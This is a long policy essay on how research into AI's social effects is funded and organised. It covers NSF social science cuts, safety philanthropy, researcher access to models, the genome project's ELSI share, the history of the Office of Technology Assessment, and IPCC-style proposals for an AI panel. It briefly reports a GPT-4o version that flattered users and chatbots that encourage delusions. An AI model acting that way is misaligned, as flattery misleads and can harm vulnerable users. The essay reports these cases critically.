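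In April 2026 NSF's leaders announced that they would close the social science directorate. The directorate awards about $247 million a year, nearly two thirds of federal grants in its fields, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*. Researchers and scientific societies have sued to stop the closure. They point out that Congress had told the agency to cut the directorate's budget by no more than 5 percent, as Common Dreams' *Scientists Sue as Trump Administration Tries to Deliver 'Crushing Blow'* reports. The White House says it wants dominance in advanced technology and calls the social sciences ideologically driven.

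New grants had already slowed. Riddle reported in the radio story *The potential consequences of cutting funds for behavioral science* (2026) that the directorate had made only seven awards by 28 May, compared with hundreds in a normal year. It may have made more since, because the US fiscal year runs to the end of September. But in August, NSF invited proposals in 12 areas of basic research and left out the social science directorate, according to COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026).

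The computer scientist Aron Culotta told Riddle that almost all the ways AI can go wrong occur where people and machines meet, citing mental health and attachment to chatbots as examples. NSF still funds the machine side. It is hard to say how many studies of AI's social effects have disappeared, partly because the public record is poor. Ross (2026), in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*, writes that the agency has not updated its list of terminated grants since June 2025. Courts have restored some grants, and in April 2026 NSF suspended two of those again, along with 16 others at Berkeley.

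### A few large donors

Philanthropists funded AI safety research before governments took much interest. In 2015, ten years before the Alignment Project began, the Future of Life Institute used a $10 million donation from Elon Musk to fund 37 projects. The largest donor since then has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2025 it offered about $40 million in a single call for technical safety research. No complete accounts exist, but informal estimates put philanthropic spending on AI safety at roughly $100 million a year in the mid-2020s.

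Other foundations support AI ethics. In 2017, a group that included the Knight Foundation and the Omidyar Network committed $27 million to research on ethics and governance. In 2023, ten foundations pledged more than $200 million, and in 2025 a coalition led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar pledged $500 million over five years. The 2025 pledge is as large per year as the estimate for safety, but it also covers education, culture, labour and democracy, so only part of it will fund research.

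Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the safety donors' influence in "Democratising Risk" (2021), a paper about the study of human extinction and other global catastrophes. They argued that a small and unrepresentative group had built the field around contested moral views, including the view that the number of people who could live in the far future matters enormously. Someone who accepts this will treat a tiny chance of extinction as more important than certain harm to millions of living people. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to assess how likely a catastrophe is separately from how bad it would be, and to give the public more say in both.

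Funding matters to the argument because a researcher who depends on one donor has a reason not to question that donor's assumptions. In a post that accompanied the paper, Cremer wrote that some colleagues had advised against publishing it because they feared for their funding. Their advice shows that they expected a penalty, but not that a donor would have imposed one.

The donors' defenders reply that nobody else was funding this research. That was largely true in the early years, and it is a good answer to the charge that philanthropists pushed out other work. It is a weaker answer to criticism of the subjects they chose. Safety donors mostly fund work on how AI could cause a catastrophe, while ethics donors mostly fund work on unfair treatment. A chatbot that encourages delusions fits neither category well, which may partly explain why so few people studied the problem before 2025.

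A field with few donors can also lose its funding suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, set up in February 2022 by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, planned to give away at least $100 million that year, much of it for work on AI and pandemics. His company went bankrupt in November, and some recipients never got the money they were promised. Public money can disappear too, as it did in the NSF cancellations, so the stronger case is for having several kinds of funder. A psychologist who lost a federal grant on misinformation could still apply to a foundation.

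### Access to models and usage data

Funding does not help researchers much if a company owns the evidence they need. AI companies decide who may use a model without its safety filters, who may see it before release and who may read what users write to it. AISI advertises "priority access to top models" as a reason to work there, which suggests that most academics have little such access.

Outside researchers can test the public version of a model, but the terms of service may forbid the probing that safety research requires. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to suspend or sue people who test their systems in good faith. A company's employees have better access but less independence. Timnit Gebru, co-author of the 2018 study of face-analysis programs, left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She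 says Google fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. A year later she opened an institute with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur.

Usage data is harder to get than models. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish studies of how people use their chatbots, and some are valuable, but the companies choose the questions and outsiders cannot check the underlying conversations. Misinformation researchers faced a similar problem with social media. X ended free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread, in 2024. The European Union's Digital Services Act now lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines. The rule covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as one of these services.

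Companies have a good reason not to hand over conversations, which can be as private as medical records, but hospitals let researchers study those records under strict conditions. Another model is the committee that controls access to the DNA screening data, although Microsoft chose to share that data.

### The Human Genome Project's fixed share

Another way to fund neglected questions is to reserve a share of the main research budget for them. In 1988 James Watson, who was about to lead the genome programme at the US National Institutes of Health, said part of its money should go to ethical and social questions. The share began at about 3 percent and rose to 5 percent, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. Lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and doctors competed for this money with one another instead of with the laboratories.

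The funding created a lasting field, usually known as ELSI (ethical, legal and social implications). Its researchers studied privacy, consent, and what people do when they learn that they carry a dangerous gene. In 1997, a task force that grew out of the programme recommended better oversight of genetic tests. ELSI work also informed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops US health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. The programme was only partly responsible for that law, since patient groups and legislators had campaigned for it for over a decade.

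It had less influence on the science. The clearest case concerns the project's DNA donors. Some early samples came from people who had not given proper consent or whose identity laboratory staff knew, and in 1996 the project's funders issued rules that required consent and anonymity. Laboratories then collected new samples. Even so, about 70 percent of the reference sequence came from one anonymous man, and the magazine Undark reported in 2024 that the consent form had told donors to expect no more than 10 percent of the sequence to come from any one person.

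A committee of the House of Representatives complained in 1992 that the programme had no means of turning its research into policy. Critics also objected that the genome institute was paying for the study of its own work. The programme's supporters could answer that the grants were never meant to direct the sequencing, and that a law passed years later is a reasonable return on 5 percent of the budget.

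Copying this for AI requires deciding what to take a share of, because companies pay for most AI development. The genome project had a public budget that Congress controlled, and the share kept coming because the law required it. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers proposed that companies and governments spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That year OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

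A legal minimum would also need to cover outside researchers' access to AI models. The genome grants changed laboratory practice where the rules concerned finding donors, which the laboratories had to do anyway. The nearest equivalent in AI is the testing a company does before releasing a model, and outside researchers can influence that testing only if the company lets them see the model in time.

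## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to bring research on technology to lawmakers. The office studied the likely consequences of technologies across many fields and produced about 750 reports, papers and memoranda before Congress closed it in 1995.

### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the 1960s Congress voted on large scientific programmes with little scientific advice of its own. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often relied on testimony from the scientists who had thought of a programme and would spend its money. The Congressional Research Service's history *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes several legislators who felt outmatched by the president's experts.

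In the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, Congress directed the new office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. It wanted to know about physical, biological, economic, social and political effects, so the office had to draw on many disciplines. Some legislators objected that existing agencies could do the work, perhaps more cheaply.

Congress gave neither party control of the office. Its governing board had three senators and three representatives from each party, plus the director, who had no vote. The board's chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board, the director or the chair of a committee could request an assessment, and a committee chair could also forward a request from the committee's minority.

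The office's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to a peak of $21.3 million in 1995. From 1985, the law limited it to 143 employees, who relied heavily on contractors for specialist knowledge.

Giving early warning sometimes conflicted with serving committees, which mostly ask about the bills in front of them. The second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities, including the effects of technology on productivity, inflation and employment. According to an encyclopedia article, *Office of Technology Assessment*, this was truer to the original idea, but Peterson had not accounted for the office's other purpose of serving committees.

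### One assessment, from request to report

The office's study of factory automation began with a public workshop on robotics in 1981. Three committees and a House subcommittee on labour standards then requested a full assessment. The committees dealt with the economy, labour and commerce, so the study had to cover both competitiveness and jobs. Under the office's usual procedure, staff wrote a proposal and the board decided whether to go ahead.

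*Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984), the finished report, lists a project team of five, led by Marjory Blumenthal. Its advisory panel of 24 included managers from IBM and Deere, three trade union officials, four academics and a Wall Street analyst. The panel criticised the work but did not have to agree on the report, for which the office took sole responsibility. That let the staff report a disagreement between a robot maker and a union without negotiating a compromise.

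The team also hired contractors, among them the economist Eileen Appelbaum, the survey firm Westat and a group at MIT. The office commissioned 18 case studies, 14 on education and training and four on working conditions, and held workshops on the technology, the industry and the labour market. Nearly 30 other outsiders reviewed or contributed to the work, including mechanical engineers, government economists and union training officials. One of the MIT contractors, Harley Shaiken, also sat on the advisory panel, so writers and advisers were not strictly separate.

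Engineers contributed a realistic picture of the machines. In 1984 robots were well established only for spot welding, spray painting and some materials handling. The team concluded that factories without production workers would remain a remote possibility for at least 10 to 15 years.

The team used this in its economic analysis to forecast employment. It expected no large rise in national unemployment in the 1980s, because factories would adopt the machines slowly and employment depends strongly on how much a factory produces. But it did expect trouble around the Great Lakes and in the Middle Atlantic states, where many metalworking factories were. It also expected demand to rise for engineers and repairers and fall for machine operators, labourers and clerks.

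The workplace case studies found effects that employment figures would not show. Machine operators who did not write their own programs found computer-controlled machines less challenging than conventional ones. Some maintenance workers were under great stress because breakdowns in expensive, tightly connected systems cost so much. The education research found that weak reading and mathematics skills were already making it harder to retrain some workers who had lost their jobs.

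Some of the most useful findings came from combining fields. Factories needed programmers for the isolated machines they were buying, but the engineers expected factories to connect design and production, which would reduce the need for programming. A training college that looked only at current vacancies could therefore prepare people for jobs that would soon disappear.

In the last step, the team described four policy strategies without recommending one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also sets out policy options without recommending any.

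| Strategy | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Keep current policies | It may be too early to know what government should do | Other countries may benefit first, and the chance to prevent harm may pass |
| Promote the technology | Industry could compete better with foreign factories | Unemployment and working conditions could get worse |
| Invest first in workers | Training could prevent problems and reduce later spending on people who lose their jobs | Productivity might not rise enough to keep up with other countries |
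| Do both | Industry could become more competitive with less social harm | Government would have to coordinate many programmes |

The report makes no recommendation, but a reader could easily conclude that the staff preferred the fourth strategy, since the only drawbacks listed for it are administrative and legal burdens.

The forecast about regions has held up fairly well. A 2020 study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that, from 1990 to 2007, employment and wages fell in US local labour markets that were more exposed to industrial robots.

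The assessment appeared in April 1984, about three years after the workshop. The committees had preliminary work on jobs and training sooner, because the staff published it in March 1983 as *Automation and the Workplace*.

The office studied clerical work separately, in *Automation of America's Offices*. A machinist who lost his job and looked for office work would have moved from one study's subject to the other's. In a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Richard Sclove criticised the office for this kind of gap, arguing that it failed to identify the social effects that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact.

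### Why Congress closed the office

In November 1994 Republicans won both chambers of Congress for the first time in 40 years, after promising to shrink the government. Closing the office would show they were willing to cut Congress's own spending. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while the decision was pending, quotes a Senate Republican committee's view that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, praised the office's staff but said other agencies did the same work.

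Saving money does not fully explain the decision to close the office. Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving its work to the Congressional Research Service, with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million. The House adopted a transfer of this kind, but the Senate's spending committee objected that it would harm the research service, and the final law closed the office instead.

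Some Republicans also thought the office was biased. Edward Kennedy, a leading Democrat, had been involved with it since its earliest days and chaired its board in 1993 and 1994. In a 1980 book, the journalist Donald Lambro accused the office of writing reports to suit Kennedy. The sharpest dispute concerned a 1984 paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of trying to discredit the plan. The office's director had three outside analysts review the paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage called the three unsympathetic to missile defence, though it praised the office's general quality controls.

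Other evidence suggests that the office had a good reputation in both parties. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* cites a 1990 survey in which no congressional staff member called the office "not useful" and half called it "very" useful. A 1993 study by two think tanks, one conservative and one centrist, found that members of both parties considered it highly credible. Both findings predate the election, so they are weak evidence of the views of the legislators who arrived in 1995.

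Legislators also complained that the reports were slow. A full assessment often took 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former Republican committee chairman, said that too many arrived well after Congress had made its decision. But some reports were still in use years later. The New Republic reported that in November 2001, after the anthrax mailings, legislators at a hearing cited the office's 1993 report on biological and other weapons.

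In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber questioned the common view that experts who work for politicians end up taking sides. Presidential advisers have one boss, who may value loyalty more than accuracy. The office served many committees with conflicting aims, and would have lost some of its support by pleasing only one side. Bimber argued that neutrality was therefore a strategy for survival, but that it left the office with many satisfied readers and few legislators who needed it enough to defend it when the new majority wanted cuts.

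However, neutral answers do not guarantee a neutral choice of questions. Committee chairs made many of the requests, and Democrats controlled every House committee from the office's first year until 1995. The board's equal membership reduced this problem but didn't remove it. Sclove also argued that the office gave a misleading impression of objectivity, since deciding what to study and which effects matter involves value judgements. According to Keiper's *Science and Congress* (2005), Republicans opposed reviving the office mainly because they believed it was biased.

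The election best explains the timing of the closure, because the office was no slower in 1995 than in 1985 and the complaints about bias were at least 15 years old. Bimber's account helps explain why the office's supporters in both parties could not save it. It is harder to judge how much the suspicion of bias mattered, because a legislator who disliked the office's conclusions could give cost as the reason for opposing it.

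### Collingridge's dilemma

People who complained that the office was slow assumed that a faster one could have reported in time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a deeper problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

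Lead in petrol was one of his examples. Oil companies began adding it in the 1920s to make engines run better. By the time governments were seriously trying to remove it, carmakers had designed engines that needed leaded petrol and oil companies had built refineries to supply it.

The automation study shows both sides of the dilemma. The staff saw an opportunity to act because factories had barely begun to use the machines, but this also meant the staff had little experience from which to predict the effects. James Fleck, a lecturer in Collingridge's unit at Aston, was among the outsiders who reviewed or contributed to the study.

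Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised decision-makers to expect mistakes, look for them, and prefer technologies that are easy to correct. AI systems differ a good deal in this respect. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, but a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. An employer that has replaced its translators with software and reorganised around it would also find it hard to go back. The UN's scientific panel on AI faces the same problem of timing.

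This is a reason for an office like OTA to reassess the same technology every few years. A first report could identify what to measure, and a later one, written before the technology became too difficult to change, could check whether the predicted harm had appeared.

### The Government Accountability Office and European parliaments

After 1995 Congress turned for a while to the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The Academies' committees usually try to agree on a recommendation, but Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that many legislators would rather have a trustworthy account of their options.

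In 2001 Congress asked its auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to try technology assessment. The first assessment, on fingerprint scanning and other biometric checks at borders, came out in November 2002. GAO had published 16 assessments by 2019, when it created a science and technology team. The team began with 49 people, and GAO planned to expand it to as many as 140.

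A 2018 GAO report on AI, based on a meeting of experts, covered cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services. Later reports dealt with medicine and with generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. An April 2025 report examined generative AI's energy and water use together with its risks to people, such as unsafe answers and loss of privacy. GAO said firm conclusions were difficult, partly because companies do not disclose some important technical information. The law lets GAO demand records from federal agencies, but this is little help in assessing a private company's model.

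Critics have doubted that auditors are suited to this work. The American Action Forum, a policy group, said that GAO's reports offered fewer policy options than OTA's had. Auditors usually check what an agency has done against a rule or a goal, but an assessment of a new technology has to consider effects that no rule covers.

European parliaments began setting up similar bodies before the American office closed. France created one in 1983, in which members of parliament lead the studies. The Netherlands, Denmark, Britain, Germany and the European Parliament followed by 1990. The British office mostly writes briefings of a few pages, which suit busy legislators better than a 400-page report. In Germany, a research institute in Karlsruhe does the work under contract to the parliament.

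Denmark became known for the consensus conference, in which a small group of ordinary citizens questions experts over several days and then writes its own report. Sclove wanted an American office to involve the public in this way. The Danish body involved the public but also lost its core government funding, in 2011, and continued as an independent foundation.

### Attempts to revive the office

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could restart the office by appointing a board and providing money. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million, but the final spending law left it out. In 2019 and 2022, Representative Mark Takano introduced bills to revive the office. He and two senators tried again in 2023, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*.

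On 29 October 2026 Takano, three other Democrats and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a new version. It would rename the body the Congressional Office of Technology and address several of the old complaints. The office would have to respond to requests for technical help within 14 days, without needing the board's approval. The board would still approve major assessments and, as far as practicable, would have to balance those requested by each party. The director would report the figures for each party every year, and the board would publish them. The office would also coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work.

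These rules address the weakness in Bimber's argument, because anyone could see whose questions the office was answering. The two-week deadline helps less. Two weeks is enough to explain how a chatbot works or to comment on a draft bill, but the automation team needed much longer for its case studies. If quick requests took up most of the staff, the office would have little time to look for effects that no legislator had asked about, although the bill does require it to look for emerging trends.

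FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* reports that the bill specifies no funding and that its supporters most recently sought $6 million. That is less than a fifth of the old office's last full budget, which was worth $33.4 million in 2019 prices. The office could still start small. Congress closed another of its advisory bodies, the Administrative Conference of the United States, in 1995 and revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

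The current argument for independent advice resembles the one Bartlett made in 1963, but the concern is now reliance on companies rather than on government scientists. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, a report on Congress's shortage of technical staff, describes company briefings taking the place that independent experts might otherwise fill. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, as much as the revived office might cost in a year.

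Another objection is that Congress already receives more advice than it can use. In 2019 a panel of the National Academy of Public Administration noted that committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015. It recommended strengthening GAO and the research service, and creating a small advisory office to help committees hire scientists. The panel did not evaluate reviving OTA, because it thought Congress had already chosen GAO for the job. Panel member Michael McCord doubted that Congress would keep supporting an office it had declined to restore for almost 25 years.

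The bill had only about two months to pass before the end of the congressional session. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, but this does not guarantee the office's return. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority. An office that answers to all the committees should threaten them less, but the old office had the same advantage and Congress still closed it in 1995.

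## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model for AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews research on climate change for 195 member governments but does no research of its own. Its assessments have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a Reuters report. No single government can close it the way Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, but it can lose members and money. The United States, its biggest funder, withdrew from it and dozens of other international bodies in January 2026, according to Semafor's *US withdraws from key UN climate treaty and 65 other groups* (2026).

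Since 2023, several groups have proposed a body like the IPCC for AI. The IPCC is an attractive model partly because climate change is also a chain of effects that crosses research fields. Economists study what drives emissions, physicists study how much emissions warm the planet, and ecologists, doctors and agronomists study the effects of that warming.

### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC's authors work in three groups, each of which writes its own report. One report covers the physical science, another the impacts and how people can adapt to them, and the third mitigation, meaning ways to limit emissions. A shorter synthesis report then draws on all three.

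Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the Bureau, a committee of scientists elected by governments, chooses among them. The IPCC (2024) says it wants each chapter team to include people from different disciplines and regions, and both new and experienced authors. Authors volunteer their time. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the Bureau chose 664 people from 111 countries out of 3,771 nominees (IPCC, 2025).

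Outside experts comment on the first draft, and governments join them in commenting on the second. Any expert can register as a reviewer, and the authors must answer every comment on these drafts in writing. The sixth assessment, finished in 2023, drew 206,478 comments over all its stages, according to the IPCC (2024). An economist can therefore question a chapter by physicists and get a reply that anyone can later read, which few journals would arrange.

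Governments then meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists take part to keep every change consistent with the full report (IPCC, 2024). Governments accept the full report without discussing each line. The summary matters most politically because its sentences later appear in ministers' speeches, news coverage and negotiations, as the book chapter *The Politics of Approval* describes.

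A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute later, but approval also lets governments remove what they dislike. In Berlin in 2014, they cut several figures comparing the emissions of richer and poorer countries from the mitigation summary, though the figures remained in the longer report. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) notes that critics have also accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

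A full cycle takes about five to seven years. The UK government expects the seventh to run until 2029, but that schedule is in doubt. Some countries want all three reports before a UN review of climate action in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia, Saudi Arabia and others want more time, arguing that scientists in poorer countries need longer to publish research and to fit unpaid IPCC work around their jobs. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026 governments failed to agree on a timetable for the sixth meeting in a row. In December they agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable decision until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports would be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026.

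### One scenario through the three groups

Climate researchers in different fields can combine their results because many of them start from the same scenarios. A research community separate from the IPCC writes these scenarios, starting from five stories about how the world might develop this century, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways.

In the second story, population, incomes and technology roughly follow past trends, and world population peaks at about 9.4 billion around 2070. Modellers at a research institute near Vienna turned this story into emissions with a model of energy, land use and the economy. The basic arithmetic is

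CO₂ emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × CO₂ per unit of energy.

If population grows by 0.5 percent a year and income per person by 2 percent, while the energy needed per dollar falls by 1.5 percent and the CO₂ per unit of energy by 1 percent, the changes cancel out and emissions stay level. In the SSP2-4.5 scenario, which combines the second story with some climate policy, CO₂ emissions stay near current levels until mid-century and then fall, without reaching zero by 2100.

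The 4.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the scenario's emissions trap by 2100 compared with pre-industrial times. Climate centres around the world ran their models on the same emissions. From these runs and other evidence, the physical science group estimated warming of 2.7 °C by 2081–2100, with a range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C. As a rough check, doubling the CO₂ in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C, so 4.5 watts would eventually warm it by about 3.5 °C. The estimate for this century is lower mainly because the oceans take centuries to warm.

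The impacts group then concluded that 3 to 29 percent of the land species assessed would probably face a very high risk of extinction at 3 °C of warming, compared with 3 to 14 percent at 1.5 °C.

The mitigation group compared SSP2-4.5 with about 1,200 other scenarios. It sorted them by temperature using simple climate models tuned to match the physical science group's findings. SSP2-4.5 fell among those that keep warming below 3 °C but not below 2.5 °C. In the scenarios that keep warming below 2 °C, greenhouse gas emissions typically fall by about a quarter between 2019 and 2030, and global output in 2050 is 1.3 to 2.7 percent lower than it would otherwise be, not counting the damage the cuts prevent.

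So an ecologist can use an economist's work without learning how to build an economic model. This is multidisciplinary work in the sense used earlier, and the scenario connects the disciplines.

However, the chain runs mostly in one direction. The income projections for the five stories leave out climate damage so that other researchers can add it without counting it twice. As a result, a farmer whose harvests fail in the impacts report still has the income projected for her without climate damage. Results also pass slowly from one field to the next. The newest climate model runs came too late for most studies of impacts, so the impacts group relied largely on studies that used an older set of scenarios.

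### Which disciplines the reports draw on

In *Physical and economic bias in climate change research* (2011), Andreas Bjurström and Merritt Polk studied which journals the IPCC's third assessment (2001) cited, and which it cited together. Natural science dominated, especially the earth sciences, and economics dominated the social sciences. The earth, biological and social sciences stayed largely separate, and most integration was between closely related fields. Bjurström and Polk concluded that the research community has a physical and economic bias and that the IPCC carries it into policy.

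The shortage of social sciences other than economics matters because economists and sociologists ask different questions about the same emissions. An economist can calculate that insulating a house would pay for itself in eight years. It may take a psychologist or a sociologist to explain why the owner still doesn't do it, or a lawyer if the house is rented.

Later evidence suggests that the IPCC is only partly to blame. Researchers sorted more than 400,000 climate papers by topic and found that recent IPCC reports cited more social science than its share of the literature would predict, and too little engineering and agricultural research on solutions. This is compatible with Bjurström and Polk's result, because the literature itself contains little social science for the IPCC to review. Indra Overland and Benjamin Sovacool estimated in 2020 that the natural and technical sciences received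 nearly nine times as much funding for climate research as the social sciences from 1990 to 2018.

The IPCC has also changed some of its practices. All three groups worked on its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, and the 2022 mitigation report included its first chapter on demand and the social side of cutting emissions. In January 2024, governments decided to keep the three groups for the seventh assessment (PreventionWeb, *Call for nominations*), but the IPCC planned the first joint meeting of lead authors from all three for December 2025 in Paris (IPCC, 2025). Researchers could repeat Bjurström and Polk's analysis on the finished reports to check whether the meeting helped.

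### The biodiversity panel's nexus assessment

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is the IPCC's counterpart for nature. It forms new groups of authors for each subject, so it can build an assessment around the links between fields. Its "nexus" assessment, which 165 experts prepared over about three years, covers biodiversity, water, food, health and climate together. Governments approved the summary in December 2024.

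One of their examples is bilharzia, a disease caused by parasitic worms that live in freshwater snails. Doctors usually treat it with drugs, but patients catch it again when they go back to the water. Fertiliser that washes off fields feeds water plants, which shelter the snails. In rural Senegal, a project reduced water pollution and removed the plants, and infections in children fell by 32 percent. The problem crossed several fields, because agronomists study the fertiliser, ecologists the plants and snails, and doctors the disease. A joint solution worked better than drugs alone.

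The assessment also compared scenarios in which policy favours one concern over the rest. When food came first, nutrition improved but biodiversity and water suffered. Putting climate first could harm biodiversity and food, because climate measures competed with them for land.

The nexus assessment found only 186 scenarios, from 52 studies, that covered at least three of its five subjects, while the IPCC's mitigation group had about 1,200. Assessing interactions depends on someone having studied them. The number of possible links also grows quickly as subjects are added. Five subjects have 20, counting each direction separately, while the twenty sectors in the earlier AI example have 380. Anyone planning a nexus assessment for AI would have to choose a few subjects, such as work, education, mental health and security, and would probably miss effects outside them.

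### Proposals for a panel on AI

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, proposed an "IPCC for AI" in the *Financial Times*. They argued in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023) that politicians were about to regulate something they did not understand. Their panel would regularly evaluate what AI models can do, what risks they pose and where they might be in three years. It would do no primary research and make no policy proposals, which they thought would keep it cheap and free of conflicts of interest.

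Eight days later they and five others published a fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). It proposed a panel of experts from around the world, with stable funding and no regulatory power. The panel would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing information. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was a coauthor, so people with a commercial interest in AI helped to design the body that would assess it.

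Like the IPCC, the panel in this plan would not do its own research or prescribe policy, but it would share little of the IPCC's structure. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists and researchers to lead it instead of diplomats, so no government would approve the summary. The fuller version of the plan limited the panel to safety and security and left other questions to other bodies. Such a panel might well have noticed that AI could help someone design a toxin, but it would have had less reason to employ a psychiatrist or a labour economist.

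After a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, and Oxford's Martin School, Pouget and colleagues wrote a paper proposing two bodies, because they argued that no single one could be fast, rigorous, broad and acceptable to every government at once. Under their proposal, the UN would work with its member states on slower reports about the benefits and risks of AI, and independent scientists would report every year on the risks of the most advanced systems. Governments now have both an independent report and a UN panel. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) traces the panel to a resolution of August 2025.

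For the UN's part, Pouget and colleagues compared three existing bodies.

| Body | Subject | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Climate | Approve summaries line by line |
| IPBES | Biodiversity | Help set the scope of each assessment and approve summaries, usually in less detail |
| UNSCEAR | Radiation | Supply data, request reports and comment on drafts, but do not approve them |

They preferred something like the IPCC, because negotiating a text together builds political support for it. They thought UNSCEAR's lighter approach worked partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

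Several organizations were considered as a permanent host for the yearly report. The government AI safety institutes had technical staff but represented only a few, mostly rich countries. The OECD had a long record of yearly reports but could hardly include China as an equal. The International Science Council, which links scientific bodies around the world, was more independent but relied on funding for individual projects.

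### Why AI is harder to assess than the climate

The most obvious objection is that the IPCC is too slow for AI. Four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of the Boston laboratory trial, and the IPCC could not finish one round of review in that time. The delay comes more from the rounds of drafting, comment and approval than from the deadline for new research, since the sixth assessment could cite papers accepted up to about one to three months before the final draft. A yearly report would need shorter rounds, but long cycles allow the thorough review that makes the results credible, as Tony Oweke argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Publishing a quick report each year and a thorough one every few years seems a reasonable compromise.

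Company secrecy is a harder problem. Public weather stations and satellites measure the temperature, so no oil company can withhold it, but AI companies hold much of the best evidence about their models and users. Suleyman and Schmidt argued that a trusted panel would create an expectation that companies report to it, and that it could collect public information if they refused. Pouget and colleagues wanted trusted intermediaries to receive company data, remove sensitive details and pass on the rest. The committee that controls the DNA screening data already does something similar. But a company that found signs in its logs that its chatbot had harmed people would have more to lose than Microsoft did, so a legal duty to report would probably achieve more than an expectation.

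AI researchers also lack a common quantity like the rise in global temperature, which climate researchers share. Suleyman and colleagues replied that the panel would help to produce agreed measures where they were missing. That is hard to reconcile with Suleyman and Schmidt's promise to stay out of primary research, because someone has to build and run the tests.

The IPCC's first report, published in 1990, offers a precedent. It set out an exchange rate between greenhouse gases, which governments later used in the Kyoto Protocol. On recent estimates, a tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of CO₂ over a century. The figure is a simplification, since methane does most of its warming in the first two decades, but it lets governments add up emissions of different gases.

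A single score would help less with AI than global temperature does with climate. Agronomists know roughly what two degrees of warming does to wheat, but a psychiatrist can't tell from a model's test scores whether it will agree with a user's delusion. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users, for example, did well on OpenAI's usual tests.

Shared scenarios may be easier to copy than a shared unit. The climate scenarios began as stories, and Karger and colleagues similarly asked economists and AI experts to forecast growth under the same three descriptions of AI progress. Psychiatrists, teachers and security analysts could start from those descriptions too. But AI scenarios would need to let the projected effects change the course of AI progress. In GATE, economic growth pays for the computing power that produces better AI, so leaving out that feedback would remove much of what the forecasters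 disagree about.

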